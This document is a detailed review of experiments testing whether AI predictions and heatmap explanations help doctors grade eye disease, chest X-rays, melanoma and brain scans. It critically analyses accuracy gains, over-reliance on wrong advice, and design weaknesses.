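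Individual cases with three doctors per condition are weak evidence. If the assistance did nothing and each doctor had an even chance of grading a difficult eye correctly, exactly two of the three unassisted doctors would be wrong and all three assisted doctors right in about 5% of such eyes. Among hundreds of diseased photographs, Google could have found several such cases by chance. The averages over all readers are much better evidence, and they support the claim about grades.

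Other coverage was similarly favourable. Health Imaging's headline, *Eye doctors using AI beat unassisted docs, AI alone*, holds for the retina specialists but not for the general ophthalmologists, who only matched the network. In Ophthalmology Times, Rahimy stressed the gain in sensitivity and "little to no loss of specificity", and the article does not mention the healthy eyes that doctors graded as diseased.

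Papers citing the study also vary in how well they report its results. Singh and colleagues write that the system with heatmaps made grading more accurate than unassisted experts or model predictions alone, though they add that accuracy fell on eyes without DR. If "model predictions alone" means the grades-only condition, the paper doesn't support this claim for most cases. Van Craenendonck and colleagues give a fuller account, reporting that doctors overcalled healthy eyes but did so less as they gained experience.

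### Limits of the experiment

Google built the network and employed much of the team. Sayres was a Google employee, Taly had helped invent integrated gradients, and Rahimy was a paid consultant to the company. They had reasons to hope that the heatmaps would work, so their report that the heatmaps mostly didn't help, and sometimes hurt, is more credible than a favourable result would have been. The gain from showing grades suited their interests, so an independent team would need to confirm it.

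The experiment produced perhaps 18,000 readings, but they came from only ten doctors. If one doctor tends to overcall, that tendency affects all of her readings. Taly and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard method for modelling right and wrong answers, to test whether assistance helped. If their test treated the readings as independent, it made the evidence look stronger than it is. They don't mention in their abstract whether they allowed for this.

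The averages also don't show how the doctors did when the network was wrong. It missed the exact grade in 42.5% of the diseased eyes, so they had many chances to follow bad advice. Doctors who saw only the network's grades were right about as often as the network, which would happen if they always followed it, or if they corrected some of its mistakes and made an equal number of their own. A heatmap is supposed to help a doctor tell good advice from bad, and an average over all eyes can't show whether it did.

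The doctors graded photographs, with no patient in the room and no referral to explain. The photographs came from one American provider, which had also supplied some of the network's training images, so a programme with other cameras could get worse advice. All the graders were eye doctors. In a 2018 talk reported in Ophthalmology 360's *More on Deep Learning Algorithms to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, Rahimy pointed out that optometrists, endocrinologists and internists would use such systems too and would need different levels of assistance. A general physician who can't recognise a microaneurysm is less likely to notice that a green mark is on healthy tissue, and may never learn to discount it as the ophthalmologists perhaps did.

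## Later reader studies in eye disease

The 2019 experiment did not show whether its heatmaps added little because doctors don't need a map or because those maps were poor. Researchers in Germany and China have since compared doctors working with and without other kinds of heatmap, in DR and in a corneal infection. None of the studies below showed readers integrated gradients, so they are only indirect evidence about the method. Two of them measured the effect of the map separately from that of the network's prediction. In both, most of the gain in accuracy came from the prediction, and the map's clearest effect was on reading time.

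### A network that produces its own map

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* describes a network, built by researchers in Tübingen, whose heatmap is part of the calculation behind its prediction. Djoumessi Donteu, Ilanchezian and colleagues had introduced the design in *Sparse Activations for Interpretable Disease Grading* (2024), arguing that post-hoc maps often give clinicians nothing they can act on.

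The network divides a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels into overlapping patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It scores each patch for evidence of DR using only the pixels in that patch, averages the scores and converts the average into a probability. The grid of patch scores is the map. Integrated gradients needs a baseline to divide up a network's output, but this map doesn't, because the output is the average of the patch scores. During training, the researchers also penalised large scores, which left most of the map close to zero. The map shows which patches raised the prediction, but not what in those patches did so.

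The design makes the network somewhat less accurate. On 6,956 test photographs, it separated healthy eyes from eyes with any DR with 90.6% accuracy, against 91.4% for ResNet-50, a standard network that the team trained on the same data. The Tübingen researchers call this performance comparable. But the interpretable network's sensitivity was 70.9%, against 76.5% for ResNet-50. It missed about 100 more of the 1,838 diseased eyes and raised about 50 fewer false alarms. A lower threshold would not close the whole gap, because the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which covers all thresholds, was also lower (0.904 against 0.935).

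The researchers say the approach suits early diabetic retinopathy, where the lesions are small and local. They warn that it may explain advanced disease less well, because the lesions can cover large parts of the retina.

### How often the boxes contained a lesion

Doctors in the reader study saw boxes instead of a coloured overlay. The software drew at most 12 boxes, each the size of one patch, around the places with the highest scores. To check the boxes, three ophthalmologists marked the lesions on 65 test photographs, 20 with mild and 45 with moderate DR. The team then measured precision, the share of boxes that contained at least one marked lesion. They did the same with five public collections and with boxes from post-hoc maps of the standard network.

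| Collection | Interpretable network | Guided backpropagation on the standard network |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own test photographs | 0.941 | 0.656 |
| IDRiD (India) | 0.804 | 0.140 |
| E-Ophtha (France) | 0.656 | 0.030 |
| FGA-DR (United Arab Emirates) | 0.872 | 0.336 |
| DIARETDB1 (Finland) | 0.881 | 0.000 |
| DDR (China) | 0.965 | 0.249 |

The researchers tabulate results only for guided backpropagation. For integrated gradients, they plot precision against the number of boxes and write that its boxes were also much less precise than the interpretable network's.

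The scores for guided backpropagation are surprisingly low. Ayhan and colleagues ranked it among the two best of 14 methods on the IDRiD photographs, but here only 14% of its boxes on that collection contained a lesion, and none did on the Finnish photographs. Boxes placed at random on the team's own test photographs hit a lesion about 10% of the time. A method that never hits one is probably marking something else consistently, such as the edge of the photograph, or the conversion from map to boxes went wrong. The conversion also puts pixel-level methods at a disadvantage, because their strongest points can be isolated specks. This would apply to integrated gradients too, so its poor result may be partly due to the boxes and not only to the attributions.

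The published article gives two figures for the interpretable network on the team's test photographs, 0.960 in the text and 0.941 in the table. In the 2024 preprint of *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, the table also had 0.960, and its figures for most of the other collections were slightly higher than the published ones. The team probably recalculated the table and left the old number in the text.

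Precision also depends on which ophthalmologist's marks are used as the reference. According to the preprint's appendix, it was 0.709 against the first one's marks, 0.610 against the second's and 0.923 against the third's, who must have marked many spots that the others left out. When a box had to contain a lesion that all three had marked, precision was 0.545, still far above that of the random boxes.

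The boxes were least precise in eyes with mild disease, where the researchers most wanted them to help. Ophthalmologists had marked a lesion inside 78% of the boxes in these eyes, compared with 97% in eyes with moderate disease. The researchers call this a minor difference. They didn't measure how many lesions the boxes missed because, they argue, a doctor doesn't need to see every lesion to make the diagnosis.

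### What six ophthalmologists did with the boxes

Six ophthalmologists with 4 to 17 years of experience decided whether photographs showed any DR, including mild disease. They worked unaided, with the network's prediction and confidence, or with the prediction, confidence and boxes. Each condition had 60 photographs, 20 each of healthy eyes, mild DR and moderate DR. The researchers don't give a number for accuracy on moderate eyes, but it can be calculated from the other rows.

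| | Unaided | Prediction | Prediction plus boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Accuracy, healthy | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy, mild DR | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy, moderate DR | 78% | 82% | 81% |
| Seconds per photograph | 15.2 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The prediction raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points (P = 0.0001), and the boxes added another 2.8. Six doctors read 60 photographs, giving 360 readings in each condition. They were right in 220 readings without either aid, 273 with the prediction, and 283 with the prediction and boxes. The difference between the last two is ten correct answers, or fewer than two per doctor on average.

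The boxes may have improved accuracy only on mild disease. Doctors caught 14 more of the 120 mild readings with the boxes than with the prediction alone. The researchers stress that, compared with unaided doctors, accuracy on mild eyes improved significantly only when doctors had the boxes (P = 0.0003, versus 0.096 with the prediction alone). However, the direct comparison between the two assisted conditions, which isolates the effect of the boxes, was not significant (P = 0.13). The evidence is suggestive, and a larger study could settle whether the boxes help.

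The article's introduction mentions a 17.5% improvement in accuracy for mild DR. This number matches the gain over all photographs, from 61.1% to 78.6%. Most of that gain came from the prediction. Among eyes with mild DR, accuracy rose 25 points from the unaided level.

With the boxes, doctors raised three more false alarms in 120 readings of healthy eyes, a difference that could easily be chance. Taken at face value, the figures resemble the 2019 result for referable disease, where doctors with heatmaps found slightly more disease but also raised slightly more false alarms. At these rates, if 200 of 1,000 eyes had mild DR and 800 were healthy, doctors with the boxes would find about 23 more mild cases and raise about 20 more false alarms.

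### Photographs that the network got wrong

The team chose the photographs so that the network classified 15 of every 20 correctly, an accuracy of 75%, compared with 90.6% on the full test set. The change was greatest for healthy eyes. The network wrongly flagged 25% of them in the reader study, about eleven times the 2.3% it flagged in the test set.

The doctors did not simply copy the network's predictions, although their 75.8% accuracy with the prediction was almost exactly the same as the network's own. For healthy eyes, the doctors were right in 101 of 120 readings and the network in only 90, so they overruled it in at least 11 of the 30 readings where it had raised a false alarm. With the boxes, they overruled it in at least 8 of the 30.

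When the network was wrong, the team found no significant change in the doctors' accuracy with either form of assistance. They conclude that the network's errors did not harm the doctors' decisions. But the study had 90 such readings per condition, too few to rule out a ten-point fall in accuracy.

They report that, where the network was right, boxes improved accuracy over the prediction alone with P < 0.0001. This P value is probably a mistake. In their other results, the boxes added ten correct answers in total and made almost no difference where the network was wrong (P = 0.95), so the gain where it was right must have been about ten answers in 270, or four points. A difference of that size would not produce such a small P value.

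Some of the network's apparent errors may have been correct. The team showed two clinicians 30 photographs that were labelled healthy but that the network had confidently called diseased. The boxes typically contained signs such as microaneurysms or exudates, though the clinicians judged them too few or too slight for a diagnosis. In two published examples, the clinicians disagreed about whether the eye had DR because they could find only one microaneurysm. On the international scale, an eye with only microaneurysms has mild DR.

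A doctor who spotted a real microaneurysm in an eye labelled healthy would be marked wrong, which may partly explain why unaided doctors were right about only 57% of the healthy eyes. The network was also trained on grades from the same collection as the study's answer key, so its predictions would tend to pull doctors towards that collection's grading habits and raise their scores even if some of their diagnoses got no better.

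### Weaknesses of the Tübingen design

Three of the six readers also co-wrote the article and had marked the lesions for the localisation test. They knew what the team hoped to find and had more practice than an ordinary doctor at looking for lesions in this kind of photograph.

The order of the conditions may matter too. The researchers number the tasks from one to three, with the boxes last, and don't describe randomising the order. If everyone read in that sequence, the benefit of practice would look like a benefit of the boxes. It is also unclear whether the doctors saw the same 60 photographs each time. They could have remembered some of them if so, and otherwise one set may have been easier than another. The 2019 design ruled out this memory problem.

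Practice alone does not easily explain the faster reading, since doctors were no quicker in the second task than in the first. But the prediction was new to them in the second task, and reading it may have taken up the time that practice saved.

The statistical test treated all the readings as independent, although the same six doctors produced them. If some doctors were generally stricter than others, the reported intervals are too narrow. The researchers did not calculate beforehand how many readers they needed.

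The mixture of photographs also limits what the study can show about screening. Two thirds showed DR, compared with about a quarter of the test set. Half of the DR cases were mild, and none was severe or proliferative. The results therefore apply to the boundary between no disease and its first signs. Most programmes refer patients at moderate disease, and on moderate eyes neither form of assistance made a significant difference.

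No doctor in the study read photographs with integrated gradients or any other post-hoc map. The interpretable network's boxes contained more lesions than those from post-hoc maps, but the study can't show that doctors would have done worse with the post-hoc boxes.

### Fungal infections of the cornea

Fungal keratitis is an infection of the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and can cause blindness. Growing the fungus in a laboratory takes days, but doctors can look for its threads, called hyphae, with a microscope that scans the living eye. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, tested whether a neural network and its heatmaps helped ophthalmologists find hyphae.

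The design closely follows that of the 2019 experiment. Nine ophthalmologists each read 1,089 images once, a third of them unaided, a third with a histogram of the network's prediction, and a third with the histogram and two maps. The maps were Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation to bring out fine detail. Three readers were experts in corneal disease, three had intermediate experience and are called competent by the researchers, and three were novices in their third year of training. For each image, each group had one reader in each condition, so no condition had stronger readers or easier images.

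| Accuracy | Unaided | Prediction | Prediction plus maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 96.6% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| Competent | 91.0% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Novices | 80.7% | 89.0% | 90.7% |
| All readers | 89.4% | 93.3% | 94.2% |

The maps added 1.7 points for novices, 0.7 for competent readers and 0.2 for experts. The prediction had added 8.3, 3.1 and 0.3. Less experienced readers gained more from both, and the maps added less than the prediction at every level.

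Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors can do better with maps than with an unexplained prediction. Their P values don't test this, because each one compares an assisted condition with unaided reading. The confidence intervals for novices overlap substantially, at 86.6% to 91.4% with the prediction alone and 86.9% to 94.4% with the maps.

The maps barely changed the novices' sensitivity (88.5% to 89.1%) but raised their specificity from 89.4% to 92.1%. In 2019, the heatmaps had instead led doctors to report disease in healthy eyes. Xu and colleagues suggest that when the network falsely reported hyphae, the maps marked meaningless areas, which let readers see the mistake.

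This may be only part of the explanation. The network's specificity was 98.2%, so it raised false alarms on about 10 of the 567 images without hyphae. The novices' gain in specificity amounts to about 15 readings. Even if the maps had exposed every false alarm, at least five of those readings would have involved images the network classified correctly. Perhaps seeing no convincing mark made novices more willing to accept a correct negative answer.

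The network was right on 96.5% of the images, so a novice who always followed it would have beaten the 90.7% that novices reached with the maps. Even with the maps, novices overruled some of its correct answers. Only the experts scored as high as the network.

The 1,089 images came from 35 eyes, 17 with fungal and 18 with bacterial infections. Images of the same eye tend to look alike, so the study contains much less independent evidence than it would with images of 1,089 different eyes. The researchers also excluded poor-quality images, the ones a doctor would most want help with.

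Novices were slower with the prediction alone than without help (P = 0.040), and faster with the maps than with the prediction alone (P = 0.045). With the maps, they were not significantly slower than without help. The other two groups showed the same trends, but none of the differences was significant. Readers had to look at the image and then click to see the network's output, so both assisted conditions took longer than they would have with a display that showed everything at once.

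### A training course with lesion overlays

Chinese researchers also used heatmaps to teach DR grading. In *The effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based automated grading and training system*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) adapted a network developed by Tencent Healthcare to photographs from a hospital in Jinan. The network produced class activation maps, which mark the regions behind a prediction and were a forerunner of Grad-CAM. The software hid the map when the network found no disease, to avoid confusing the trainees. The hospital in Navarre does the same in its screening.

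A first-year ophthalmology resident and a medical student graded photographs. A month later, they worked through 200 examples with heatmaps and then graded again. For referable diabetic retinopathy, the resident's sensitivity rose from 91.0% to 97.2% and the student's from 83.8% to 97.6%, with no loss of specificity for either.

These gains are weak evidence that the heatmaps helped. The study had only two trainees and no comparison group that studied the same photographs without maps, so practice could explain the improvement. According to the methods section, the trainees completed a course before the second test, but the results section labels the second set of scores as grading with AI assistance. If the trainees could see the network's output during that test, their scores may reflect how well they followed it rather than what they had learned. The table also has errors. Five of the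 student's later figures are identical to the network's, and two of those, the false-positive and false-negative rates, contradict the sensitivity and specificity in the same column.

When a photograph had several kinds of lesion, the heatmap marked them all without singling out or naming any of them. The researchers suspected that inexperienced students found it hard to tell the lesions apart.

### Why time and confidence moved differently than in 2019

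In the 2019 experiment, each form of assistance made doctors slower and more confident. In the Tübingen study, the boxes cut reading time by about a quarter compared with either no aid or the prediction alone, and confidence did not change significantly.

The task probably explains much of the difference in time. Google's doctors chose among five grades, which can mean counting haemorrhages in all four quarters of the retina, and every extra mark gave them more to consider. The Tübingen doctors only had to decide whether there was any DR, so they could stop at the first convincing microaneurysm, which a box could show them. Their times fit this account. For eyes with mild DR, where the lesions are hardest to find, the boxes cut the average from 17.5 seconds with the prediction alone to 12.1. For eyes with moderate DR, the average fell from 11.7 to 10.1 seconds, which was not a significant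 difference.

Doctors also spent less time on healthy eyes, 11.2 seconds instead of 16.3. The penalty on patch scores leaves little to mark in an eye that the network classifies as healthy, so doctors can move on quickly. Google's heatmaps could mark healthy eyes too, and the doctors may have spent time checking those marks.

The faster reading among novices in the keratitis study supports the same conclusion, and practice can't explain it because the conditions were mixed. Xu and colleagues think readers hesitate when the network disagrees with them, and a map shortens the hesitation. The readers in that study and in Google's didn't know they were being timed. At least three of the Tübingen readers, who were also authors, presumably did, which may have sped them up.

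The difference in confidence may come from how often the network's advice contradicted the doctors. Google's network graded about as well as the doctors did, so most of its grades would have matched theirs. In Tübingen, the photographs were hard to grade, the doctors alone were right only 61% of the time, and the network was wrong about one photograph in four, so its advice would have contradicted the doctors more often and given them less reason to feel surer.

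The Tübingen researchers conclude that reported confidence may be less reliable than reading time as a measure of a doctor's uncertainty. Their doctors rated their confidence 3.8 out of 5 when 61% of their answers were right and 3.6 when 79% were. The fall in confidence was not quite significant (P = 0.054), but it is a reason to be wary of the 2019 finding that heatmaps made doctors more confident, since confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions.

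## Experiments in other specialties, including cases where the model was wrong

The eye studies had few readers and few wrong predictions, so they are weak evidence on how doctors handle bad advice. Experiments with chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of moles provide more evidence. As in the eye studies, the model's prediction usually improved accuracy more than the explanation did. Doctors often followed wrong advice, and image explanations did little to prevent this. None of these experiments is known to have used integrated gradients.

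### A model trained to be biased

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians were given descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. They judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways.

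The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. Each clinician judged nine cases, six of them with a prediction. Some predictions came from a model the team had trained to be reasonably accurate, and others came from models it had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia.

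The clinicians' unaided accuracy was about 73%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points. The figures for biased models with heatmaps come from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, and the rest come from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

| | Reasonably accurate model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
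| Prediction only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Prediction plus heatmap | +4.4 | about −9 |

With the accurate model, the heatmap raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. With the biased models, their accuracy fell by 11 points without the heatmap and by about 9 points with it.

If a clinic can't tell which predictions are biased, its clinicians would do worse with predictions alone than unaided once more than about 20% of the predictions were biased. Adding heatmaps would raise that limit to about 33%. That would be a real benefit, but the estimate depends on small differences between two groups of clinicians and could easily be wrong.

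The heatmaps lay over the X-rays and showed which areas the model had used. The university's account does not name the method that produced them. Its published example looks like a broad cloud of colour, unlike the scattered pixels of integrated gradients.

### Arrows and boxes drawn by radiologists

Two other experiments used the same eight chest X-rays, without a real network. Radiologists wrote the advice and drew the marks, so the experiments tested an idealised explanation that always pointed to the area the diagnosis was based on. If these marks had not helped, a real heatmap would have been unlikely to help.

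*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) studied 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Every case came with written findings and a proposed diagnosis. In half of them, arrows on the X-ray pointed to the relevant area. The researchers told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

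The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the non-radiologists (P = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (P = 0.12). The title of the paper reflects the first result. But the two gains are not far apart, and a significant gain in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. The radiologists were also right so often that they had little room to improve.

All the advice was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with it. A doctor who accepted every diagnosis without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore can't show whether the arrows helped doctors see the disease or made them more willing to agree. Doctors also agreed more often when they thought an AI had written the advice, although the advice was the same.

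Gaube and colleagues acknowledge the limitation of testing only correct advice. In an earlier study with the same cases, doctors had often failed to reject inaccurate advice, and the researchers expected that the doctors in the new study would have failed too. They wanted to test an ideal situation first. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation.

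A team led from Johns Hopkins University included wrong advice in an experiment published in 2024. It recruited 132 radiologists and 88 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, and told them the advice came from an AI tool about as good as an expert. Each doctor got correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. About half the doctors saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis, and the others saw a typical example of the proposed disease beside the patient's X-ray.

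| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on correct advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Doctors who received wrong advice gave the wrong diagnosis about three times in four. Some of them would have been wrong without it, but the experiment had no unaided condition to show how many. Other doctors saw the same X-rays with correct advice, and comparing the two groups shows how strongly the advice affected the answers. For one patient with a dislocated joint at the inner end of the collarbone, doctors given correct advice and a box were right in all 75 readings. When the tool proposed a pleural plaque, a thickened patch on the lining of the lung, and boxed an area to match, doctors were right in 3 of 23 readings.

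Boxes beat examples by 7.5 points when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, boxes did 2.5 points worse, a difference that was not significant. If the readings are treated as independent, the data are consistent with boxes being anywhere from about 11 points worse to about 6 points better. The team couldn't determine whether boxes make doctors more likely to accept wrong advice, because each doctor saw only two cases where the advice was wrong.

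It did find that doctors with boxes agreed with the advice faster, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as doctors relying on the advice without checking it. The boxes may instead speed up checking by showing doctors where to look. But when the advice was wrong, the faster doctors were no more accurate, so at least in those cases the check did not work. The Tübingen ophthalmologists also read faster with boxes, which now looks less like a clear benefit, because a quick answer can come from a quick check or from no check.

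The type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful the doctors rated the advice or how confident they were. In an announcement from RSNA, the radiological society whose journal published the experiment, co-senior author Paul Yi warned radiologists against relying too much on the computer.

This experiment compared one explanation with another, so the 7.5 points don't measure the gain from adding a box to a bare diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues' 3.4 to 5.7 points are the better estimate of that gain, but only for correct advice.

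### Melanoma with and without reasons

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues in Heidelberg asked 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, to decide whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The study used a real network, including its actual errors. Each clinician judged 14 lesions, with one repeated, in three phases at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first phase, saw the network's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with an explanation in the third.

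The explanation text named features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and outlines showed where the network had found them. The outlines came from Grad-CAM, which is usually applied only after training. Here, the researchers had also trained the network to bring its Grad-CAM maps closer to areas that dermatologists had marked. They chose outlines because the dermatologists who advised them found that a coloured heatmap hid the lesion and forced them to switch between two pictures. The same complaint could apply to any dense overlay on a photograph of the retina.

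Average accuracy was 66.2% without help, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the diagnosis and explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not significant (P = 0.34). The clinicians had already seen the same lesions twice by then, and any practice effect would have made the explanation look more helpful than it was.

Accuracy hardly changed, but clinicians agreed with the network more often when they saw the explanation as well as the diagnosis (79.5% of cases) than when they saw only the diagnosis (77.1%; P = 0.009). When the network was wrong, they agreed with it in 63.0% of cases without the explanation and 67.9% with it, a larger increase but not a significant one (P = 0.126).

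These figures may explain why accuracy barely moved. The network was right about 81% of the time, so out of 1,000 lesions it would be right on about 810 and wrong on about 190. The clinicians' answers would be roughly as follows.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis plus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a correct diagnosis, of 810 | 651 | 666 |
| Agreed with a wrong diagnosis, of 190 | 120 | 129 |
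| Clinician right, of 1,000 | 721 | 727 |

The explanation led clinicians to accept about 15 more correct diagnoses and about 9 more wrong ones. This would be expected if it made them more likely to accept the model's advice in general, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses also rose by about 12%, and their trust in the network's diagnoses rose by about 18%. Chanda and colleagues treat this as a reason to expect wider use of such systems. But raising trust without raising accuracy is an improvement only if doctors trusted the system too little before.

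### What a doctor has to notice

Over-reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is wrong. Heatmaps are supposed to prevent this by showing the doctor when the model used the wrong part of the image. In the Michigan experiment, the biased model predicted pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, and the heatmap marked bone outside the lungs. The model was estimating the patient's age, and low bone density is common in old age. To reject the prediction because of that heatmap, a clinician must complete five steps.

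1. Look at the X-ray and compare it with the map, instead of reading only the prediction.
2. Notice that the marked areas lie outside the lungs.
3. Remember that pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so the bones are not evidence for it.
4. Conclude that the prediction is unreliable, and not that the map is imprecise or that the model can detect something people can't.
5. Work out the right diagnosis from the symptoms, tests and X-ray.

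Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in this patient. The first three steps shouldn't be hard for people who treat lung disease every day, so many of the failures probably came at the fourth. A heatmap does not resolve that step, because the fault may lie in the model or in the method that drew the map, as with the odd-looking retinal maps discussed earlier. Jabbour told the university that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

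The other experiments don't show which step failed either. In the Johns Hopkins team's experiment, doctors had to open the X-ray before the advice appeared, but most still ended up with the wrong diagnosis when the advice was wrong. This makes it less plausible that they erred because they had no chance to form their own view.

The Michigan example is also unusually easy because the marks were plainly in the wrong place. In Biswas and colleagues' retinal photographs, integrated gradients marked real lesions in nearly all the eyes with moderate disease that the network had misgraded. A doctor who checked only the location would have accepted most of those wrong grades, perhaps with more confidence than before. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for cases where persuasive explanations lead people to trust wrong advice.

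Chanda and colleagues describe how a heatmap can mislead a dermatologist. The map marks the lower left of a mole, the dermatologist finds a suspicious feature there, and she assumes that the network relied on it. The network may have relied on something else in the same area, such as a pen mark left by a surgeon.

*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports similar evidence from interviews with radiologists who staged cancer from body scans. They could use one type of explanation to check individual lesions and catch errors there, but they could not use it to check how the system turned those lesions into a stage. That step resembles going from lesions to a DR grade.

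Integrated gradients would probably make the second step harder than the Michigan heatmaps did. The method scatters marks widely, so some fall on healthy tissue even when the grade is right. A doctor who rejected every prediction with stray marks would reject most of the correct ones too. Doctors learn to ignore stray marks, and may then also ignore the ones that reveal a fault.

### The case that explanations help

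Some experiments have found gains. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw explanations had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those who saw only the AI's output. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 8.3 points, so the gain may be small but is unlikely to be zero.

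Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease. If that figure is their sensitivity, the explanations must have raised specificity from about 68% to about 77%. The keratitis novices in the previous section also gained specificity from maps, but Google's heatmaps lowered it in 2019. An explanation may help a doctor dismiss a false alarm when the disease would be large enough to see in the marked area, but may not when the only evidence is a red dot that could be dust.

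A second melanoma experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, also found a gain. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's diagnoses alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations (P = 0.013). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Supporters can also point out that doctors reject a lot of good advice. Even with the explanation, Chanda and colleagues' clinicians rejected roughly one in five of the network's correct diagnoses. An explanation that only made doctors more likely to agree with the network would still raise their accuracy, as long as the network was right more often than they were on the cases where they disagreed. But if a change of camera or patient population made the network worse, the same explanation would do harm, and it would not warn the doctors.

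Explanations could avoid this if they raised trust more for right predictions than for wrong ones, and there is a little evidence that they can. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. When both their first answer and the AI's prediction were wrong, they moved towards the right answer after seeing the explanation. The researchers suggest that the explanation made them reconsider their reasoning. The study used text and lay readers, so the result may not apply to doctors looking at heatmaps.

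Most measurements of trust don't separate right predictions from wrong ones. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven imaging studies. Four found greater trust with explanations, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. In Chanda and colleagues' study, clinicians' trust averaged 7.6 out of 10 when they agreed with the network and 4.8 when they disagreed. Their trust was also slightly higher when the network's reasons for a melanoma diagnosis matched their own.

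Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help novices most. Novices gained most from the keratitis maps, and Gaube and colleagues' arrows produced a significant gain only among non-radiologists. In the first melanoma study, however, clinicians with more experience of examining moles under magnification gained more from the explanation, though the correlation was weak (0.2). Those who rarely did such examinations had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when the explanation was added. These results may differ because the explanations were of different kinds. An arrow shows a novice where to look, but a phrase like "polymorphous vessels" is only useful to someone who knows what such vessels look like.

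In the Johns Hopkins study, when the tool's advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the tool reported high confidence, while radiologists did so only if it reported low confidence. The researchers had drawn tighter boxes for the high-confidence cases, so box quality may partly explain the result.

### Pooled evidence

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments in many fields, is the most general summary. It distinguishes human augmentation, where people with AI do better than people alone, from human-AI synergy, where they do better than both people alone and the AI alone. The researchers found no synergy on average, because the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

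The medical experiments mostly fit this pattern. The clinicians in Chanda and colleagues' study improved with the network's help but still performed worse than the network alone, as did the novices in the keratitis study. In Google's 2019 experiment, retina specialists outperformed the network when assisted, but they had already matched it unassisted. Synergy therefore seems more plausible when the doctor is at least as good as the model, because a weaker reader has less basis for deciding which advice to overrule.

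Average synergy does not isolate the effect of the explanation. Experiments that test doctors unaided, with the prediction, and with both the prediction and an explanation are more useful for this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes another experiment of this kind, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the explanation added, and the last increase was not significant. The explanation was SmoothGrad, which, like integrated gradients, scores individual pixels from gradients. This makes the experiment the closest to integrated gradients of those outside eye care, although Krishna and colleagues found that the two methods rank pixels very differently.

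The table compares the gains in accuracy in percentage points, including the two eye studies from the previous section.

| Experiment | Explanation | Gain from the prediction | Further gain from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, accurate model (Jabbour and colleagues) | Heatmap | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Melanoma (Chanda and colleagues) | Grad-CAM outlines and text | 6.1 | 0.9 |
| Brain scans (35 neurosurgeons) | SmoothGrad | 5.2 | 0.8 |
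| Fungal keratitis | Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Early DR, Tübingen | Boxes from the network's own map | 14.7 | 2.8 |

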